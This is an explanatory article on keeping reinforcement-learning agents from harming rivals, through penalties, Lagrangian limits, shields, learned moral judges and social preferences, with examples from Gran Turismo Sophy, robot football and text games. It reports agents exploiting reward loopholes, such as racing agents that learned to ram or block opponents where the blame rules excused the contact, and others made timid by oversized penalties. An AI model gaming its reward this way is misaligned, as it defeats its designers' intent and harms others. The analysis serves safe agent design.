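These figures assume the agent has to spend five steps aiming. If the rival walks into its line of fire, the agent doesn't have to spend any, and removing the rival for 25 steps is worth about 4.4 apples. A penalty of 4 would therefore stop the agent from hunting its rival but not from taking an easy shot. To prevent all tagging, the designer has to base the penalty on the largest gain the agent could get from a shot, rather than the average gain.

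The penalty needed to deter a tag depends on how much the shooter gains from it, which can differ greatly from how much the rival loses. In the field with 0.8 apples a step, the shooter gains so little from a tag that a penalty of 0.2 is enough to keep the rival from losing about 8 apples.

A very large penalty can deter harmless behavior, because the software can also penalize an agent for things it did not do. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 13.7 apples because the software detects only one tag in four. If the software also penalizes the agent wrongly once in every 50 steps that it spends near its rival, the agent loses an average of 0.27 apples on each of those steps and picks only 0.2. Even an agent that never fires then does best to leave the apples near its rival alone.

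A larger penalty also doesn't help if the software always misses the same kind of tag. If it never detects shots from behind, the agent can learn to shoot from behind, and raising the penalty from 14 to 1,400 won't change that. Sony's researchers ran into both problems, wrongful penalties and predictable misses, when they trained an agent to race.

### Too polite, then too rough

Gran Turismo is a series of realistic PlayStation racing games by the studio Polyphony Digital. In 2020, the newly founded research company Sony AI began training an agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, to beat the game's best players. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022), published in *Nature*, describes the result.

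Racing's rules against dangerous driving are vague. Drivers accept a small amount of accidental contact. In more serious incidents, human judges called stewards decide who deserves a penalty by considering the context, including how the contact affected the cars immediately afterwards. This is similar to how Richens and colleagues define harm. The agent received a much cruder signal, which showed that its car had touched another but not which car had caused the contact or whether a steward would have punished it.

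The agent also had a direct reason to push. Its main reward was for progress along the track, and with this reward alone it learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a crash by overtaking. The researchers therefore added a passing reward, which for each nearby car was

(gap before the step) − (gap after the step)

The gap is the distance in metres to the rival car, negative when the rival is behind. If the rival is 10 metres ahead before the step and 9 metres ahead after it, the agent receives a reward of 1. The reward is the same whether the agent sped up or the rival slowed down, so the agent can gain as much by knocking a rival back as by driving faster. Over short distances, this works like a margin reward.

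Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team tried to counteract this. The agents in the team's first tests against skilled players at Polyphony Digital had trained with a penalty for every collision they were involved in. They sometimes braked for no good reason when another car was near, and gave way when one approached. Because the penalty also applied to collisions that the other driver caused, the agents could avoid it only by keeping their distance. A human player who noticed this could have bullied them off the road. To demonstrate the effect, the researchers trained an agent with a very large penalty. The agent pulled over at the side of the track, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone.

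The team next tried to penalize the agent only for collisions that it caused. They considered training a classifier to predict which car was to blame for a collision, but they did not have enough collisions that people had already judged. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the examples they had and on conversations with stewards. They tried several sets of rules, and under each one the agents found ways to hit an opponent without being penalized.

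Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. An agent trained under a rule that excuses some collisions learns which ones carry no penalty. The rule may have classified most of the earlier agents' collisions correctly, but the next agent trains against that rule and will have more of the collisions that the rule wrongly excuses.

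Just over a week before their first public race, which was held in July 2021, the agents raced against some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers. (In Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer sportsmanlike conduct*, project lead Peter Wurman says it was two weeks before.) The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked those who tried to pass. The studio concluded that agents like these would be thrown out of the event. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) says that they were crashing into opponents "on purpose". The company's earlier account blames loopholes in the reward, which would explain the crashes without any purpose beyond a higher return.

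### Three penalties added together

In the week that was left, the team changed the reward, trained new agents and tested them. It brought back the penalty for any collision, but kept it small, and added heavier penalties for the kinds of collision that were most likely to be the agent's fault. The reward that Wurman and colleagues describe in Nature has eight terms:

| Term | What the agent gains or loses |
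|---|---|
| Progress | Gains the distance it covers along the track, but nothing while off course |
| Passing | Gains or loses the change in its gap to each car between 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead |
| Off course | Loses an amount that grows with its time off course and its speed |
| Wall contact | Loses an amount that grows with its time against the wall and the square of its speed |
| Tyre slip | Loses more the more its tyres slide sideways (not used at Sarthe) |
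| Any collision | Loses a fixed amount when it touches another car, whoever is at fault |
| Rear end | Loses an amount that grows with the square of the difference in velocity when it hits a car in front |
| Unsporting collision | Loses a further fixed amount for hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or for a collision in a bend unless the other car ran into it from behind (Sarthe only) |

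The researchers multiplied each term by a hand-tuned weight and added the results. At Sarthe, the French circuit that hosts the 24 Hours of Le Mans, cars in the game could exceed 300 kilometres an hour. The team had tried raising the penalty for any collision there, and the agents became very timid.

The any-collision penalty closes the loopholes by applying to all contact, so the agent is still penalized when a more selective rule wrongly excuses a collision. Because this penalty is small, the agent can still race close to other cars. The rear-end penalty grows with the square of the difference in velocity, so hitting a car with five times the difference brings 25 times the penalty. A gentle bump in traffic is therefore penalized much less than a high-speed ramming, which is roughly how a steward would judge them.

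Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties by training some agents without the any-collision penalty and others without any of the three. They raced teams of four of these agents against copies of their finished agent at Sarthe and counted "questionable collisions", a rough estimate of the contacts that stewards might punish. Agents trained with fewer penalties were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting. The rest of the training stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the penalties restrained the agents.

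All three penalties require contact, but a driver can also harm a rival by leaving it nowhere to go, as Pasumarti and colleagues' drone did when its rival hit a gate frame. A car that forced another off the track without touching it would incur none of these penalties, and it would collect the passing reward for the ground its rival lost. Sony AI does not say in its account whether the new penalties reduced the aggressive blocking by themselves or whether the team had to reject the agents that still did it.

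### Why the same penalty stopped making the agent timid

The penalty for any collision had made the first agents too cautious, but the later agents raced hard under the same kind of penalty. Sony AI says this was because the later agents had become better at driving near other cars and had practised against better opponents.

A collision penalty affects a clumsy agent more than a skilled one because the clumsy agent collides more often. A driver that hits one in ten of the cars it passes loses ten times as much reward per pass to the penalty, on average, as a driver that hits one in a hundred. The same penalty can therefore keep a clumsy driver away from other cars but still let a skilled one overtake. This makes it hard to choose the right penalty at the start of a project, because the agent's skill will have changed by the end.

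Part of the improvement came from giving the agent better information, because no penalty could have taught it to avoid a braking car if it could not tell that the car was braking. The team first tried simulated rays that measured the distance to the nearest car in each direction, but these could miss a car between two rays and did not show whether a car was braking. They then divided the area around the agent into a grid, but the agent's estimates could jump when a car crossed from one cell to the next. The final version gave the agent each car's position, velocity and acceleration, in separate lists for cars ahead and cars behind.

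The trained agent's estimates of its return show what it learned from the penalties. In a snapshot from a later race, with an opponent alongside on a straight, the agent gave high estimates for driving straight at full throttle, even when the researchers moved it closer to the other car, but its estimates fell sharply for steering into the opponent. Sony AI describes this as an aversion to causing a collision, though the agent was estimating only its own return.

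The choice of practice opponents mattered as much as one might expect the reward to. An agent that raced only against copies of itself was badly prepared to race people. At a difficult corner, a human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent following close behind will hit the car and receive a penalty. In chess or Go, by contrast, an opponent's mistake can only help. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained the agent against a mix of the game's built-in drivers and agents selected from earlier experiments.

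To measure the effect, the team trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents and then raced them against the finished agent:

| Practice opponents | How the agents raced |
|---|---|
| The game's built-in drivers only | Caused many collisions and scored moderately |
| Earlier agents that tended to cause accidents | Avoided other cars and were not very competitive |
| A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents | Scored best and caused the fewest questionable collisions |

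So agents trained with the same collision penalties became reckless, timid or balanced, depending on whom they had practised against. The timid ones had presumably learned that being near any car tended to end in a collision, whatever they did. The other drivers' aggression affected them in the same way as the faulty software in the apple field, which penalises an agent for standing near its rival. The built-in drivers, by contrast, were too alike to teach an agent how to handle anyone else.

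### The two races of 2021

On 2 July 2021, four copies of Gran Turismo Sophy raced as a team against four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. The teams raced on three tracks, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double. The same teams met again in October.

| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Team points, Sophy–humans | 70–86 | 104–52 |
| Contact by Sophy's team | Two infractions and one warning | Two penalties at Sarthe |
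| Contact by the human team | One infraction | One penalty and two warnings at Sarthe |

Nobody disqualified the agents in July, so the week of changes had worked. But Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends that they lost because they had become too timid. In a later history, Sony AI noted that the agents had won two of the three races and attributed the loss to their weak tactics among several cars at high speed, which the race at Sarthe exposed. Both explanations could be true, but neither account includes a test that would separate them.

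The October victory also doesn't show what the penalties contributed, because by then the researchers had enlarged the networks, improved the training and the practice opponents, and made small changes to the reward and to what the agents observed. It is unclear whether the agents became cleaner drivers. They received two penalties for excessive contact in the last race alone, although counts this small could easily be due to luck.

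People also played a large part in choosing which agents raced. Even after an agent's results stopped improving, further training kept changing its behaviour a little, so the team saved thousands of versions. It first filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off the course. The remaining versions took skill tests and raced one another, and a committee of researchers reviewed the scores and watched videos. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital then raced the best candidates and reported how they behaved. A penalty makes bad behaviour less common in training, and these checks gave the team a chance to reject agents that still behaved badly.

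The start at Sarthe was the most difficult part. Eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight sequence of bends. A group of identical agents got through fairly smoothly, but a mixed group of agents and people always bumped into each other. The researchers tried many versions of the reward to find an agent that would start acceptably without losing too many places. In October they used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that. Even so, the agent that started in front collided with a human driver in the bends, slid off the track and fell to last place, though it still won the race.

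Sony AI later returned to the idea of blame. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists a baseline reward for a newer version of the agent. It includes a complicated penalty for collisions judged to be the agent's fault, which scales with the square of the difference in velocity, and a separate penalty for any collision. A fault-based penalty seems more usable when it is not the only penalty for contact.

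### Keeping robot footballers apart

A penalty can apply before two players touch. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an agent to play one-against-one football by self-play in simulation, then ran it on real humanoid robots about half a metre tall. The reward included a penalty for "interference", meant to discourage the robots from fouling each other.

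The penalty applies when a robot is within a metre of its opponent, and its size is

cos θ

where θ is the angle between the robot's direction of movement and the direction of the opponent. A robot that walks straight at a nearby opponent loses 1 at every step. One that walks past at a right angle loses nothing. The software needs only the positions and velocities of the two robots, and it never has to decide who caused a collision. On the other hand, it charges a robot for approaching an opponent even if it stops in time.

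The penalty is small compared with the 1,000 a robot gains in reward for scoring a goal or loses for conceding one. The robots make 40 decisions a second, with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision. Walking straight at an opponent for a full second therefore brings a total penalty of about 33, while a goal two seconds after the robot sets off adds about 448. Charging at the opponent would increase the robot's expected reward if it raised the chance of that goal by more than about 7 percentage points. So the penalty will probably remove pointless barging but not a foul that reliably leads to a goal.

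The robots' behaviour is consistent with this. When the ball was far from the opponent, the agent's network gave low values to positions around the opponent, which Haarnoja and colleagues attribute to the penalty. When the opponent was near the ball, the network gave higher values to positions between the ball and the agent's own goal. In ten trials with a motionless opponent in possession, the agent first moved between the ball and its goal to block a shot, then approached both the ball and the opponent despite the penalty.

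In ten other trials, the researchers placed a motionless opponent between the agent and the ball. The agent walked around it every time and scored nine goals. It might have avoided the opponent even without the interference penalty, because a collision would have slowed it down. Haarnoja and colleagues tested removing only the two reward terms that encouraged speed, so their results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

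The weights for all these terms came from an extensive search. The paper suggests that keeping limits separate from the reward might give better results than adding everything into one sum.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Much of the work in the racing project went into finding the right terms and weights for the reward function, and Ma and colleagues tested whether language models could find them instead. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a list of the variables available in Gran Turismo 7 and a one-sentence goal of winning races while obeying the usual rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship". The model had to turn this into a reward function in code.

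Each run of the full system had four rounds:

1. GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and a filter kept the five that best matched earlier judgements of good driving.
2. The researchers trained an agent on each of the five.
3. GPT-4.1, which can interpret images, compared the agents in pairs from videos and driving data, and the system picked the overall winner.
4. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments, which went back to GPT-4o for the next round.

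The researchers evaluated each final agent by starting it in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They also measured how long it spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. To set a limit for each measure, they trained five agents on Sony AI's own reward and used the worst of the five results. They counted any agent that exceeded either limit as finishing last, however well it had raced.

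The researchers ran the full system ten times and compared it with two simpler versions:

| System | Runs within both limits | Runs that beat Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system with a language model's comments instead | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A person's comments made the largest difference. Without them, the agents tended to exceed the limits on contact and time off the track. All 200 reward functions that the full system used to train agents included a term to discourage collisions, and 59 per cent included a reward for overtaking cleanly. But the models had no reliable way to determine whether an agent trained on those terms would drive cleanly.

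GPT-4.1 could tell fairly well which of two agents drove better, so its judgement was not the obvious weak point. When ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents, they agreed with one another 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74 per cent of the time. But the better of two agents may still be a rough driver, and a comparison gives little guidance on how to change the reward. A person can give more specific feedback, such as that the agent keeps hitting cars in the bends.

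The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict much better than chance, and each run collected at most 40. The limits are also a rough test of sportsmanship. Time in contact includes collisions that other drivers cause but excludes forcing another car off the road without touching it, so a steward could still penalize an agent that stays within the limits.

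Sony AI nevertheless presents the experiment as a sign that reward design is becoming possible to automate when people can state the objective in words. Ma and colleagues are more cautious and say that their system still relies on a person for consistent results. OpenAI has since replaced the models they used, and a newer model might need less help. But the experiment covered only one car on one track, so it doesn't show whether the approach would work for a different race, let alone a different game.

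An agent's behavior can be sensitive to the balance between reward terms. In a final test, Ma and colleagues took the reward functions from two of their weaker runs and changed only the weights, until the rewards rose and fell almost exactly as those of their best run did. They then retrained the agents. One reward function produced agents that finished in better positions than before but collided more. When a reward adds all its terms together, the reward for gaining places can offset the penalty for extra collisions.

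## Can harmful moves be forbidden instead of penalised?

Designers can set a limit on how much harm the agent may do, or block harmful actions before the agent carries them out, instead of adding penalties to the reward.

### A limit on harm

The usual way to set a limit is a constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to work by Altman in 1999. At each step the agent receives a second number besides its reward. This is the cost, and it measures whatever the designers want to limit. In the apple field, the cost could be 1 for every tag and 0 otherwise. The agent then looks for the policy π with

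the highest J_r(π) for which J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. Apples and tags no longer count towards the same total, so no number of apples can make up for going over the limit.

Most learning methods can only maximise a single number, so researchers usually turn the limit back into a penalty, but one whose size changes during training. This is the Lagrangian method, and the size of the penalty is the multiplier, λ (lambda). It works in a loop:

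1. Train the agent for a while on reward − λ × cost.
2. Measure the cost of the resulting policy.
3. Raise λ if the cost is over the limit and lower it if the cost is under, but never let λ fall below zero.
4. Return to the first step.

The third step is

λ ← max { 0, λ + η (J_c − d) }

where η sets how quickly the multiplier moves.

Take the earlier field with 0.4 apples a step and a discount rate of 0.99. There, a penalty of about 3.4 apples per tag stops an agent from hunting its rival, and one of about 4.44 also stops it from taking easy shots. Suppose that an agent that does both makes 30 tags per episode, that one that takes only the easy shots makes 6, and that the designer sets a limit of 2. For simplicity, every tag counts in full, however late it comes. With η = 0.05, training goes like this:

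| Round | λ | What the agent does | Tags | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Hunts and takes easy shots | 30 | +1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | Hunts and takes easy shots | 30 | +1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | Hunts and takes easy shots | 30 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 4.2 | Takes easy shots only | 6 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 4.4 | Takes easy shots only | 6 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 4.6 | Holds fire | 0 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 4.5 | Holds fire | 0 | −0.1 |
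| 8 | 4.4 | Takes easy shots only | 6 | +0.2 |

From round 5 onwards, the agent repeatedly makes 6 tags in one episode and none in the next two, averaging 2 per episode.

The average ends up close to the limit because λ keeps a running total of the excess. Each tag over the limit adds 0.05 to λ, and each tag under it subtracts 0.05. λ peaks at 4.6, which corresponds to 92 excess tags, so over 1,000 rounds the agent exceeds the limit by an average of less than 0.1 tags per round. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves more generally that the long-run average cost meets the limit as long as the multiplier grows more slowly than the number of updates.

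The swings are often less regular in practice than in this example. Practical methods adjust the policy and the multiplier in small alternating steps, without waiting for the agent to finish learning, and *CSPO* (2026) warns that the standard updates can overshoot and oscillate. The agent in the example also broke the limit badly in the first three rounds, which is harmless in a simulated apple field but could cause damage if the agent were learning on a real racetrack.

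### Fixing the price or the amount

A constraint limits the average amount of harm and adjusts the penalty, called the multiplier, to meet that limit, whereas a fixed penalty leaves the amount of harm open. If the designer doubles the time that a tagged rival stays out, an easy shot becomes worth about 7.9, and a fixed penalty of 5 stops working. With a limit of 2 tags, the multiplier would rise to about 7.9 and the average would return to 2. If apples became so plentiful that tagging gained the agent nothing, the multiplier would fall to zero.

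A multiplier would also fall as an agent became more skilled and caused fewer accidents. This might have helped with the racing agents that a collision penalty made too timid.

Constraints and penalties are closely related, since an agent under a constraint is always training on some penalty. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the Lagrangian method reaches the best policy within the limit if it has unlimited data. But a designer can't always use the final multiplier as a fixed penalty. In the apple field, a fixed penalty of 4.4 would give 6 tags per episode and one of 4.5 would give none. To get an average of 2, either the penalty has to keep changing or the agent has to take only one easy shot in three.

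A constraint doesn't solve the problem of missed tags. If the software detects only one tag in four, a limit of 2 recorded tags allows 8 real ones. When several agents share a limit, it can also be unclear whose behaviour to correct. To train the agents' policies, *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides the shared cost among the agents and the moments at which they acted, but it adjusts the multiplier using the undivided total.

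A designer who wants no tags could set the limit to zero. The multiplier could then rise but never fall, because an agent cannot make fewer than zero tags. DeepMind's agents still took one action in ten at random late in training, so they would sometimes have tagged each other by accident. Each accident would have raised the multiplier further. The agents might then have learned to stay away from each other, as they would under any very large penalty.

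### Blocking the action

The most direct way to prevent all tags is to remove the beam, which leaves the agent with seven actions instead of eight. This works whatever the agent learns, but it is crude. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam in their game, the agents often stripped the field bare.

A shield blocks an action only in situations where that action is dangerous. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield. The designer supplies a rule about what must never happen, written in a formal language called temporal logic, and a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. A program treats these as a game in which the environment tries to break the rule, and finds every situation from which the agent can keep the rule no matter what the environment does. The shield allows an action only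 if it is certain to lead to another of those situations.

In one of their examples, a water tank holds 100 litres and must not overflow. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the agent might be unable to stop the flow before the tank overflows.

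The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second case, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with a shield never breaks the rule, even early in training. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the model. Both proofs assume that the real environment never does anything the model leaves out. The researchers call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach.

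Shields have been tested in several simulations. In a grid world with a moving opponent, computing a shield against crashes took 0.6 seconds, and only the unshielded agents were penalised for crashing. In another grid world, a shielded agent reached the highest reward, but an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never did. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent scored as well as it did without the shield.

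Most of these rules protected the agent or its equipment, but the same method could protect a rival. In Gathering, where two hits remove a player, a shield with the rule "never remove the rival" would allow the first hit. After that it would block any shot that might land, taking into account every move the rival could make.

With several agents the shield has to consider every combination of their actions. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, first built a single shield over all the agents, which prevents collisions by overruling as few of them as possible. On their grid maps they could not compute it for more than two agents. They then divided each map into blocks and gave each block its own shield, which has to approve any agent about to enter. The table gives the collisions among four agents over 20,000 training episodes:

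| Layout | Without shields | With a shield for each block |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 207 | 0 |
| Antipodal | 14,419 | 0 |

Shielding made agents safer but reduced their reward in the antipodal layout. Raising the penalty for collisions worked less well in the same study. Simple Q-learners still collided in some tests, and on two of the four maps they learned not to pursue their targets.

Recent work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not require designers to know in advance how the environment behaves, since they seldom do. Its method estimates the environment's behaviour from samples and builds a shield for the worst case consistent with them, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers agents that each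 see only part of the map, and reports zero collisions with its better shields.

### Where the label "harmful" comes from

Limits and shields need someone to define harm first. This is easy for a tag, which the game already records, but much harder for most of what people would call foul play. Researchers have tried to get the definition from examples, written rules and language models.

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) wanted a Pac-Man agent that did not eat ghosts, and they gave it 100 demonstration games instead of stating the rule. In their version of the game, the player gains 10 points for eating a dot, 200 for eating a ghost made vulnerable by a power pellet, and 500 for clearing the maze. The player loses 500 if a ghost catches it. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning,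 which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In the resulting reward, eating a ghost was about four times as bad as being caught by one.

| Pac-Man agent | Average points | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game's points | 1,676 | 2,170 |
| Trained on the reward learned from demonstrations | 1,269 | 1,370 |

The restrained agent ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game, out of a possible four. However, the demonstrations came from another agent, not from people. That agent lost 1,000 points for every ghost it ate, and 3 per cent of its moves were random to imitate human error. The method therefore recovered a penalty that the researchers had set themselves. "Ghosts eaten" was also one of only four quantities it could use to explain the games, so it never had to work out what the demonstrating agent was avoiding.

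The researchers also trained a controller to switch between the two policies, and a weight set how much the learned reward counted. The agent ate many ghosts at weights up to 0.215 and almost none at 0.22 and above. The apple field has the same kind of threshold.

Eating ghosts is an ordinary part of Pac-Man, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) cautions against calling the restrained policy "ethical". The experiment is better seen as a test of whether an agent can learn an arbitrary prohibition. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) produced the same "vegan" Pac-Man from written norms, which have the advantage that people can read and dispute them.

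### Text games with a learned judge

Text adventures offer far more ways to do harm than Pac-Man, so listing the harmful actions by hand takes a lot of work. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues did this for 25 games from the 1980s in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021). Their annotators spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code and rating the severity of immoral actions from 1 to 3. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

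The researchers used these labels mainly to measure behaviour, and trained a separate language model to judge actions while the agent played. The model's input was only a short sentence made of "I" and the action. If the model rated the action as immoral, the researchers subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of that action's value, which was enough to rule it out in practice. For comparison, they also tried a penalty of 0.5 in the reward, and tested both methods with a perfect judge that used the annotators' labels.

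| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned judge, penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Learned judge, actions ruled out | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect judge, penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Perfect judge, actions ruled out | 0.13 | 3.52% |

(Immorality here means harm to others, added up by severity.)

When both methods used the same perfect labels, forbidding harmful moves led to about a tenth as much harm as penalising them. The penalty was 0.5, and a larger one might have narrowed the gap. The accuracy of the labels mattered at least as much as the choice of method, and the model trained to identify harmful moves was right only 63.4 per cent of the time on a hard test of moral questions.

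Restraint seems to have barely lowered the agents' scores, but none of them got far. They collected less than 4 per cent of the available points, whereas the experts collected all of them and had an immorality score of 14.12. Some of the harm in these games may be necessary to finish them, and these agents would rarely have reached the parts that require it.

MACHIAVELLI (2023) is a later test of the same kind, a collection of 134 text games with labels for acts such as deception, killing and seeking power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of restraining agents on ten of these games. The first, an "artificial conscience" from the original benchmark, lowers the estimates for harmful actions during training. The second, the paper's own method, leaves a trained agent unchanged and mixes its action probabilities with those of a separate classifier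 that favours harmless actions.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Classifier at half weight | 15.6 | 100 |
| Classifier at full weight | 11.9 | 95 |

An agent trained to score points committed 62 per cent more violations than a random player. The artificial conscience removed about nine tenths of that increase and kept 93 per cent of the points, which looks like the best trade-off in the table. With the classifier at full weight, training has no effect on the agent's moves, so the agent scored like a random player, as expected.

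A designer can aim the classifier at a particular kind of act without retraining the agent. Steering against killing cut killing to half the level seen in random play. But each agent was steered against only one kind of act, and on average these agents still committed about as many violations in total as an agent playing at random.

A learned judge still reflects somebody's opinion of what is harmful. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system, also called Jiminy, that represents the norms of several interested parties and looks for actions that remain acceptable after their arguments are weighed against each other. If this does not settle the matter, further rules determine whose norms take priority in that situation. For a racing agent, the parties might be the stewards, the drivers and the studio that sells the game.

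### Rare harm, unlisted moves and ruthless rivals

A limit on average cost allows rare but severe harm. An agent that tags its rival 30 times in one episode and never in the next fourteen averages 2 tags per episode, the same as one that tags it twice every episode. The designer can count worse harms more heavily, but even a very severe harm will fit under the limit if it is rare enough. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that set a separate limit for each situation and use a neural network to supply the multiplier for each. The network makes the oscillations worse, and the paper tries to fix this.

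Shields don't average in this way, although some allow a small risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents crossed slippery ground beside lava with shields that allowed a risk of 0.01 or 0.001, and a few agents still fell into the lava.

A rule also misses any harmful move that nobody has listed. Suppose an agent can keep its rival from the apples either with an easy shot, which gains it 4.4 apples, or by pushing a box across the path, which gains it 3. Without a rule, the agent prefers to shoot. If the designer forbids shooting, pushing the box becomes its best way to get more apples, so the rule replaces one harm with another.

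The designer could instead measure the harm itself, for instance as the number of apples the rival loses compared with a run in which the agent stands still. This would cover the beam, the box and any other method the agent finds, but it requires a simulator that can replay the game from the same position. A trained classifier may also recognise harmful moves that nobody listed. Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers on one set of games and applied them to others, where their accuracy averaged 89 per cent. When there are few legitimate moves, listing those and blocking everything else is safer.

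Restraint can also be a weakness if rivals know about it. A car whose shield blocks any action that might lead to contact has to give way to anyone who drives straight at it. In Perolat and colleagues' game, the one agent with a beam kept eleven unarmed agents out of its territory and collected more than they did. This is only indirect evidence, because those agents were unarmed rather than restrained and their rival was not trying to exploit a rule. Little research seems to measure how much a shielded agent loses to a rival that knows its shield.

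Careful wording is part of the answer. A rule against hitting other cars leaves an agent freer than a rule against all contact, provided the software can distinguish these collisions from other contact. A rule could also allow an agent to fire only after it has been hit, so that it could still use the beam as a punishment.

Shields can also protect a restrained agent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* includes a grid world in which an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield keeps the agent out of reach even if the adversary makes the most dangerous move available, which leaves the agent free to learn its task. But an agent could stay out of reach and still lose a good patch of apples to an opponent.

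An organiser who runs the whole game can put every player under the same shield, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did. No player can then gain an advantage by making a forbidden move that its opponents cannot make. A designer who controls only one player cannot do this.

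## Can an agent be made to care how its opponents fare?

Penalties, limits and shields all require someone to decide which acts count as harmful. Designers can avoid drawing up such a list by putting the rival's own reward into the agent's. Any act that leaves the rival worse off then costs the agent something too, whether it is a shot or a box pushed across a path. Researchers call a term like this a social preference. In its simplest form, the agent trains on

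own reward + w × rival's reward

where the designer chooses the weight w. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 an apple for the rival counts as much as an apple for itself. An agent "cares" in this sense if its reward contains such a term, whatever its network has learned to represent.

### Why concern changes nothing in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, the rival's reward is −r whenever the agent's is r, so the sum becomes

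r + w × (−r) = (1 − w) × r

With w = 0.5, a win is worth 0.5 instead of 1 and a loss −0.5 instead of −1. This halves every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same. At w = 1, every result is worth zero and the agent has no reason to do anything. Above 1, it plays to lose. So no value of w makes the agent try to win gently.

To restrain an agent in such a game, a designer has to measure harm by something other than the score, such as contact or damage. Sony's racing team did this with its collision penalties. The weight then has some effect, because it shrinks the reward for winning but not the penalty. At w = 0.5, a penalty of 2 deters the agent as much as a penalty of 4 would without the weight, so the designer could get the same result by leaving out the weight and doubling the penalty.

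### How much concern stops a tag

In a mixed-motive game, one player's loss need not equal the other's gain, so the weight can change which policy is best. It stops a harmful act if

w > (agent's net gain) ÷ (rival's net loss)

Take the field with 0.4 apples a step and a discount rate of 0.99, where hunting down a rival gains the shooter about 3.2 apples. If the rival would otherwise go on collecting its 0.2 a step, the tag loses it about 4.2, and a weight above about 0.77 stops the tagging. The answer changes a lot with the details:

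| Situation | Shooter's net gain | Rival's net loss | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 apples a step, rival picks only its usual 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 apples a step, rival also picks what the shooter leaves while aiming | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 0.4 apples a step, easy shot with no aiming | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 0.8 apples a step | 0.15 | 8 | 0.02 |

In the second and third rows, every apple the rival loses goes to the shooter. The total harvest is fixed, so the zero-sum argument applies again and no weight below 1 prevents the tag. With 0.8 apples a step, most of what the rival loses goes to waste, and even a small weight prevents it. A social preference therefore works well against wasteful harm but poorly against theft. Unlike a penalty, it doesn't require the designer to foresee the harmful act. A weight of 0.5, for example, rules out any act that makes the rival lose more than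 twice what the agent gains.

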